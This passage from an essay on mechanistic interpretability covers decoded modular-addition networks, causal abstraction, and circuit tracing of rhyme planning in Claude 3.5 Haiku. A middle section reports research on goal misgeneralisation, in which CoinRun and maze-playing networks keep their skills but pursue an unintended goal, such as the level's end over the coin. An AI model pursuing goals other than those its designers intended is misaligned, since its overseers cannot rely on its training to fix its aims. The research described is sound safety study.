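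The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock. The numbers 1 to 12 are spaced 30 degrees apart, with 12 at zero degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding these angles gives 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, so 10 + 3 gives 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line and so does not wrap around.

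A network has no protractor, but it can multiply and add. Nanda and colleagues found that it proceeds in four steps.

1. It replaces each input with a cosine and a sine, which together give a position on a circle. For the input a these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network mainly uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so it places each input on five circles at once.

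2. It finds the position of the sum on each circle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It compares that position with the position of every possible answer c, using a third identity:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

   The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

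4. It adds up the results from the five circles to give each possible answer a score:

   score(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

   Here α_k is a fixed weight for each circle. The answer with the highest score is the output.

On the 12-hour clock, 10 has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 has cosine 0 and sine 1. The cosine of their sum is (0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87, and its sine is (−0.87 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5, which are the values for 1 on the clock.

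With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours on the circle. The table shows how the scores for 10 + 3 change when a second circle, on which the numbers go round five times, is added with equal weight.

| Possible answer | Score from one turn (k = 1) | Score from five turns (k = 5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
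| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The same thing happens in the real network. When the inputs are 100 and 20, the circle with k = 14 gives the wrong answer, 15, a score of 0.998, almost as high as the score of 1 for the right answer, 7. But the circle with k = 35 gives 15 a score of −0.99.

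### How good is the account?

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network and measuring its loss, a standard measure of error. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. When they removed the ten signals that matter according to the account, one cosine and one sine for each frequency, the network did worse than random guessing.

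These experiments resemble the disabling of transistors, but they are far more informative because they tested a hypothesis that predicted which deletions would do harm and which would not. Jonas and Kording had remarked that the right structure is fairly easy to test once someone has proposed it.

The account is incomplete. The formula for the scores captures 95% of their variation, and 79 neurons in the main layer do not closely follow a single frequency. But the account did help explain how the network learned. Accuracy on new sums jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data. By tracking the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, which the test results had not shown. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

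A patient person with a calculator can derive the network's outputs from its weights by following the four steps. The account also explains contrasts, such as why the output was 7 rather than 15. As with the chip, no one has to decide whether anyone was at fault. Someone who thinks operations explain everything can fairly claim this network as a success, since its behaviour can be explained without referring to goals or beliefs.

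The adding network is explained by an algorithm, which belongs to the middle of Marr's three levels, and not by a list of operations. The algorithm refers to no particular weight, and a person could carry it out on paper. A trace of the network's operations does not show which multiplications together compute the cosine of a sum. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare finding variables like this cosine inside a network to discovering subatomic particles.

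### The clock and the pizza

Later researchers disagreed about which algorithm such networks learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and varied the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs. They concluded that networks with ordinary attention use the method Nanda and colleagues had described, while networks with attention fixed at a constant value use another. They named the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

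In the Pizza method, the network averages the positions of the two inputs, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, all the pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 12 and 1, have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Pairs with another sum have midpoints on another line, and the lines divide the circle into slices. The method fails when the two inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formula for the score therefore has an extra factor that shrinks to zero for opposite inputs:

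|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues tested for this by cutting each network down to a single circle and checking whether its accuracy depended on the distance between the inputs. Accuracy fell to zero at certain distances in the constant-attention network but did not vary with distance in the ordinary network. The Pizza formula captured 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

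McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several remainders can identify one number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of answers close together on one of the circles, and only the right answer is in all the groups.

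*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. It examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as the models that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the two methods. In both kinds of model, the signals reaching the main layer of neurons had the Pizza's shape. The paper concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

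If they are right, the second of the four steps above needs correcting, because the network first adds the two positions rather than multiplying their coordinates. The circles and the cosine-shaped scores would remain part of the explanation. Everyone in this dispute had every weight of every network, so more low-level data could not have settled it. They disagreed partly about facts, such as the shape of the signals, and partly about how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same algorithm.

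### When does a network run an algorithm?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer a formal answer in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means computing every variable's value. Intervening on it means overriding a rule, for instance by fixing a variable at 1.

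Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. Two translations connect them. One, written τ, turns a state of L into a state of H. The other, written ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

In other words, it makes no difference whether one alters the network and translates the result, or translates the alteration and runs the algorithm.

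One particularly useful intervention is a swap, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input but sets some of its neurons to the values they would have had on another.

In a simplified version of their example, the algorithm takes four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. It sets B1 to 1 if A1 equals A2, and to 0 otherwise. It sets B2 to 1 if A3 equals A4, and to 0 otherwise. Its output is 1 if B1 equals B2.

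The network has four neurons in its first layer, which compute

h1 = max(0, A1 − A2), h2 = max(0, A2 − A1), h3 = max(0, A3 − A4), h4 = max(0, A4 − A3).

Later neurons compute the gap between h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. A gap of 0 counts as an output of 1, and any other gap as 0. Under the proposed translation, B1 is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, and B2 is 1 when h3 and h4 are equal.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the first layer is 0, 0, 0, 1. The gap is 1, so the output is 0. Replacing h1 and h2 with their values from a run on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 1 and 0, changes the first layer to 1, 0, 0, 1. The gap falls to 0 and the output changes to 1. In the algorithm, the same swap changes B1 from 1 to 0. B2 is already 0, so B1 and B2 now match and the output is also 1. The network and the algorithm give the same output for this swap and for all the others.

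A rival algorithm could compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compare the two results. Like the original, it outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so the two agree on all sixteen inputs and no test of behaviour could tell them apart. Looking inside the network can rule out the rival. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave the first layer at zero, but A1 equals A3 only in the first case, so nothing from the first layer onwards could represent that comparison.

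### Translations that do too much of the work

The definition has a weakness. Suppose another network's first layer just copies the four inputs, and later layers somehow work out the answer. We can translate the first two copies as B1, which is 1 when they are equal, and the other two as B2 in the same way. Every swap then comes out as the original algorithm predicts. But we could also pair the first copy with the third and the second with the fourth, and every swap would then come out as the rival algorithm predicts. Two different algorithms fit the same layer perfectly, even though the comparisons happen in the translation and not in the layer.

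Geiger and colleagues describe an even stranger case, a circuit that computes B1 and works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, without comparing the last two on their own. If B2 is defined as "whether B1 matches the final answer", the circuit translates exactly into the original algorithm. But "setting B2 to 1" then means rewiring the circuit so that the answer copies B1.

With enough freedom of this kind, researchers can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. Philosophers made similar objections to early theories of computation, which required only some mapping between the states of a physical system and those of a program.

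The usual reply is to restrict the translations, for example by allowing only weighted sums of activations, which is roughly how neurons take in information from other neurons. The network with h1 to h4 passes, because B1 is 1 − (h1 + h2). The copying layer fails, because no weighted sum of two copied inputs shows whether they are equal. The account by Nanda and colleagues does well by this standard, since they used weighted sums to read the cosines and sines from the neurons.

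The restriction needs its own justification, because a network might store something in a form that no weighted sum picks up. Geiger and colleagues think the most promising approach is to look at generalisation and prediction. A translation that fits every swap so far but doesn't help predict what the network does with new inputs would then have little value. This demand is reasonable, but it makes the choice of algorithm depend partly on what people want to predict.

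### Shorter explanations and shorter proofs

Another way to choose between accounts is to prefer the one that compresses the system most. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as faithful summary, which excludes a stored simulation of the entire system. By that standard, the 6502 simulator does not explain the chip, even though it predicts all of the chip's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also link explanation to compression, but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and not obviously easier to understand.

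Some interpretability researchers measure how much an explanation compresses a network by how short a proof it allows of some claim about the network, for example that its answers are always right. Without an explanation, the only proof may be to run every input. A larger version of the comparing network, with sixteen binary inputs, has 65,536 possible input combinations. But someone who knows that it consists of fifteen comparisons can check each comparison in its four possible cases, which takes 60 checks, and deduce how the network behaves on every combination.

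This measure penalizes incomplete explanations. Checking the adding network by brute force takes 12,769 runs, and the explanation in terms of circles should allow a shorter proof. But the proof would also have to show that the neurons that fit the explanation poorly never combine to make a right answer wrong. If the only way to show this is to run every sum, the explanation has not shortened the proof.

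### Equally accurate networks with different insides

Even a good account of one network may not apply to another. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They used swaps to look for the smallest set of attention heads, the parallel units of the attention mechanism, that carried the answer to a particular task. A single head was enough in one run, but another run needed five, even though the two models were similarly accurate (99% and 97%).

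This shows that a claim such as "this head carries the answer" describes one trained model and may not hold for another with the same design and training data. The models could still be using the same algorithm, since five heads in one model could split a computation that a single head does in another.

He and colleagues also worked out how much evidence such a claim needs. Their measure, D*, is the amount of information per experiment that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of α takes at least log(1/α)/D* experiments on average. For an error rate of 5% and a D* of 0.01, that is about 300 experiments.

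In one of their examples, two small networks have the same relation between input and output, but only one contains feedback loops. No amount of observing inputs and outputs gives evidence about which is which, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Some questions therefore can't be answered without low-level access, although that access doesn't answer them by itself. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. But simple estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims 38% of the time when the truth was close to the threshold.

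Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, found similar variation in models that share even their wiring diagram. The models simulate the visual system of a fruit fly, with connections taken from maps of real fly brains. Training on moving images set the remaining 734 parameters and produced fifty versions. Dhawan searched each version for a small set of cell types enough to reproduce the normal tuning of T4 and T5, the fly's motion-detecting neurons, and found one in 25 of the fifty. Silencing T4 and T5 nearly abolished the tested behaviour in forty versions, but not in the other ten.

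The results also depended on how Dhawan described the circuit and defined success. In six versions where the search succeeded, the solution added 4 to 9 cell types, or 13 to 31 classes of connection when Dhawan searched by connection instead. Only two of the six cell-type solutions still passed when the neurons also had to respond at roughly their normal strength.

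## A maze-playing network: finding and measuring a goal inside the operations

The adding network has no aim that people would debate, but a network that plays a video game seems to pursue a goal, such as reaching a coin. Researchers can move the coin and watch where the player goes, and they can look inside the network for whatever tracks the coin.

### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play simple video games by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In one of the games, CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. The network received only the pixels on the screen. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated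 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

The trained network reliably reached the coin. When Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random, the character still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that in a new situation a system keeps its skills but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. If the character had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of skill.

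The same thing happened in a maze where a mouse had to find a piece of cheese. In training the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when it was somewhere else, the mouse went to the corner anyway. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces this set-up to a 2019 suggestion by the researcher Evan Hubinger. In another maze the target was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the mouse went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had counted for more than shape.

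The CoinRun behaviour can be described as going to the end of the level, but the network may instead have been heading for the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The system's second output, called the critic, estimates how much reward is coming, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to improve the choice of moves. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference to it. Although the moves and the estimates came from one training process with one set of rewards, they fit two different goals, neither of which is reaching the coin.

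### Why the training record fits both goals

In the training mazes, the cheese was in the corner. If a second team had used the same mazes but wanted the mouse to reach the corner, and rewarded it for arriving there, they would have given the same rewards at the same moments. If both teams had also started from the same random weights, every weight adjustment would have been the same, and they would have ended up with identical networks. A complete record of the training therefore contains no step at which the network learned one goal rather than the other.

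The finished weights determine what the mouse will do when the cheese moves. Anyone who had them could have predicted this by running the network on a single new maze. But they would first have needed to think of moving the cheese, which comes from noticing that two goals coincide.

Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, or that give more frequent feedback, but their experiments do not establish which of these explains the mouse's preference for the corner. More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. In the maze, though, the mouse kept favouring the corner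 until the region where cheese could appear in training was quite large.

The reward in these games was always correct, so if a company sold such a player and it missed its coins, anyone looking for fault would have to examine the choice of levels.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these maze networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so the two goals coincided only roughly for this network.

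Mini and colleagues first looked at the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical formula predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The last is odd, because the straight-line distance through walls doesn't affect how long the walk takes. Mini and colleagues suspect that it still matters, but dropping it from the formula lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

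A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the screen, which makes 32,768 numbers in all. Mini and colleagues inspected these maps and found eleven channels with positive values at the position of the cheese.

They tested the channels with swaps, like those used to check whether a network runs a given algorithm. While the mouse stood at the fork in one maze, they replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. The most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the cheese position that the channels represent affects the move, and most other features of the second maze do not, though the 11% shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position. The 40% is stronger evidence than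 it may seem, because cheese in a new place may still call for the same turn, and this mouse sometimes ignores cheese.

The result was weaker when measured across every square of 30 mazes. Swapping in values from a random maze changed the move probabilities by an average of 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues say they had expected a larger gap.

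The most striking experiment changed a single number. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this control, Mini and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of each correct step towards a target and took the root that gives a typical probability per step:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

On mid-sized mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Even at 0.695 per step, the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away only about 3% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

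### Where the cheese is, and whether to want it

A goal-level explanation includes both what a system represents as true and what it aims at. Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations, but the channels look more like the first of these. They indicate where the cheese is, and something else may determine whether the mouse goes there.

Several results support this. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the picture and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in many mazes had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. Adding it had no effect. If the vector measured how strongly the network favours cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to turn towards the cheese. If it instead signals that there is cheese on a certain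 square, repeating the signal would add no information. The edits to channel 55 also failed more often when the target was far from the route to the corner.

The top-right vector is a better candidate for an aim. It is the difference in activations between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, and Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. But subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there, which is hard to explain if the vector simply controls how strongly the mouse is drawn to the corner.

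### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well despite having no built-in component for simulating the game. They asked whether it had learned to plan, which they define as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating those sequences by their predicted consequences, and letting them influence how it acts.

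For each square of the grid, Bush and colleagues tried to read two facts from the network's activations: from which direction the player will next step onto the square, if at all, and in which direction it will next push a box off it. They used only weighted sums of the 32 activations at that square. These sums predicted the player's future far better than similar sums computed from the picture of the board, so the network, rather than the reading method, had computed most of the information. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When they forced the player to stand still for five moves, the predictions kept improving.

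They then tried to change the plan by editing the network's activations. They built levels with a short solution and a longer one, and added numbers that represented "never" along the short route and the direction to take onto the long one. The table shows how often the player solved the level by the long route after these edits and after random edits of similar size.

| Layer edited | Longer walk, planned edit | Longer walk, random edit | Longer push, planned edit | Longer push, random edit |
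|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance can make the player leave its usual route, but the planned edits worked much better in every case. This is stronger evidence than the maze study offers, because the edited activations represent moves the player had not yet made, and the player then made them.

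The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It is mainly examples in which a decoded route ran into an obstacle and then changed, which Bush and colleagues describe as suggestive. They also report signs of planning in a few related networks and in a version of Pac-Man, and cite earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. They leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

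### Agent or device?

All of these studies began with a guess about the goal. Other researchers have looked for a general test of whether a goal explains a system's behaviour at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a series of moves. On the "agent" hypothesis, the system is pursuing some goal u, more or less competently. On the "device" hypothesis, it follows some fixed rule d for reacting to its inputs. Each hypothesis averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one is beforehand:

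P(moves | agent) = Σ w_u P(moves | u)

P(moves | device) = Σ w_d P(moves | d)

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid that contained four coloured balloons. They compared the hypothesis that the triangle was an agent with one of the balloons as its goal against the hypothesis that it was a device that chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the next square. In one run the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The negative logarithm of the probability of its moves was 11.31 under the agent hypothesis and 18.16 under the device hypothesis. The difference of 6.85 means the moves were e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable if the triangle was an agent. The probability that it was an agent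 is therefore 944/945, or 0.999. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of the device hypothesis.

Whether the triangle better fits the agent or the device hypothesis can depend on which goals the observer allows. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change course for another. With a single fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the agent hypothesis scored 30.3 for the same moves, much better than the device hypothesis. They accept this dependence and present the result as a subjective probability that reflects what the observer knows and assumes.

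Langosco and colleagues built the test into their definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires low reward and behaviour that fits the agent hypothesis better. They checked it on artificial routes through a small grid. A route that kept heading for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 0.07 for a route that wandered at random until it hit a memorised path. They did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun network because it quickly becomes unmanageable in a large environment.

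### Would it act differently if its actions worked differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a test based only on actual behaviour might wrongly classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because it stops the water so well. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

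Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7,

and by choosing left it is 0.3. If q falls to 0.1, or the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, these figures change places. A mouse that finds out about the change and starts choosing left is an agent. One that goes on choosing right is not, even though its behaviour was perfect before.

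The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting the cheese. Moving the coin in CoinRun was an informal version of this experiment.

On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most trained game-playing networks. If someone rewired the maze game so that "up" moved the mouse down, the maze network would keep choosing "up", because its weights no longer change and it keeps no memory of earlier frames. Retraining would produce a network that plays the new game properly, so the network and its training process together count as an agent, as do a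 thermostat and its designers. Kenton and colleagues think this is informative because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise that definition for depending on how a researcher draws the causal model. The same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on whether the model includes separate variables for things like the slipperiness of the ice. They also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no classification. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict what a system does by assuming it has a goal than by guessing.

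To calculate it, they need a prediction of how something with a given goal would behave. Let U(d, s) be the value, according to that goal, of doing d in situation s. The predicted probability of each action is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the predicted behaviour is random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. Of all the ways of achieving a given level of success, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. For a single decision with n options, the score of the actual behaviour π is

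MEG = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)],

where E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get the maximum score, 0.69.

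The same formula reproduces the problem with the coin and the maze. The table gives scores for two goals, reaching the cheese and going right.

| Where the cheese is | What the mouse does | Score for "reach the cheese" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | Always goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left or right at random | Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Left or right at random | Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
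| Left or right at random | Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |

In the first row, which represents training, both goals get the maximum score. Their scores differ only when the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only situations where someone observes the system, and they suggest that experiments like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish true goals from accidental ones.

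The "go right" column shows another limit. A wind-up toy that can only turn right would also score 0.69, and nobody would call it an agent for that. Any system whose situation fully determines its actions gets the maximum score for some goal about those actions, if the list of possible goals is long enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. The goal has to concern a later effect of the actions, such as whether the cheese disappears. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for reaching it, because β can be negative.

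A low score also doesn't show that a system has no goal. Researchers may not have thought of the right goal, and one that is easy to reach provides little evidence either way. In a small grid game, a player that always made the best moves scored 37.8 when its target was one square and 16.8 when the target was three squares wide. The player pursued both targets equally well, but more ways of playing would have reached the wider one.

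### What the channels explain

Channel 55 gives some support to the view that operations explain everything. Changing one number out of 32,768 can send the mouse to another part of the maze, and the change takes effect through ordinary multiplication and addition. This result fits well with Kim's view that mental states have causal powers if they reduce to physical ones. It also counts against the idea that talk of the cheese is only a convenient way of speaking, because something inside the network corresponds to the cheese's position and affects what the mouse does.

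But researchers found that number by asking where the network represents the cheese's location. They also found that values from an entirely different maze can replace the originals without much effect, as long as the cheese is in the same place, and this pattern is easiest to describe in terms of the cheese's location. Similarly, in Sokoban, we need the idea of a route to see why certain numbers on certain squares belong together.

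I would not count this as a clean win for goal-level explanation, however.

The mouse goes for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The best available account of its choice is a statistical formula that is wrong about one time in six. Nobody has traced the steps from the eleven channels to the final move. Until someone does, we can only partly explain, at either level, why the mouse chooses the corner over the cheese.

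## A language model that plans a rhyme: how far tracing reaches in large systems

No one has traced how the maze network chooses its moves. But in March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published traces of this kind for a much larger system, the company's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A readable substitute

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for tracing. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by building a second network from parts that are easier to interpret. Their method has five steps.

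1. They train a replacement for the model's layers of neurons. Its units, called features, must reproduce the output of those layers, and the training penalises having many features active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Only about a hundred are active at any one token, and many of these respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

2. They correct the replacement for one prompt. On its own, the best replacement for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers therefore add whatever is missing at each layer as an unexplained error term, and copy the attention patterns from the original. For that prompt, the outputs then match exactly.

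3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one. With attention held fixed, the input to a feature t is a plain sum over everything that feeds into it:

   input(t) = Σ a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

4. They prune the graph. Keeping about a tenth of the features costs about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows can remain, so the researchers sort related features into groups by hand and label the groups.

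5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential, because the replacement could reach the right output by a different route from the original's. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried it on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. They suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

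### The word at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, it could have improvised the line and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end, and the researchers expected to find that it did.

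The graph for the last word led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features that are active before comparisons.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead. They also suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. This made "green" a likely ending when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

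In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end a line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote about a "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense, but it ends with the injected word instead of one planned to rhyme.

The planned word largely passes List's two tests for a difference-making cause. Removing the rabbit features changes how the line ends, and adding them usually makes it end in "rabbit", even in other poems. The planned word also helps explain why the model wrote "like" rather than something else, since the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". This is a small goal-level explanation, and the researchers confirmed it by altering numbers inside the model.

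The model may not plan its rhymes in every poem. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the replacement model had no features for the planned word, or the language model improvised.

### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other handles only the last digits: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95.

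This method differs from the one in the fully decoded adding network, and parts of it are also active when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the volume's year, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the year the model predicted changed from 1995 to 1998.

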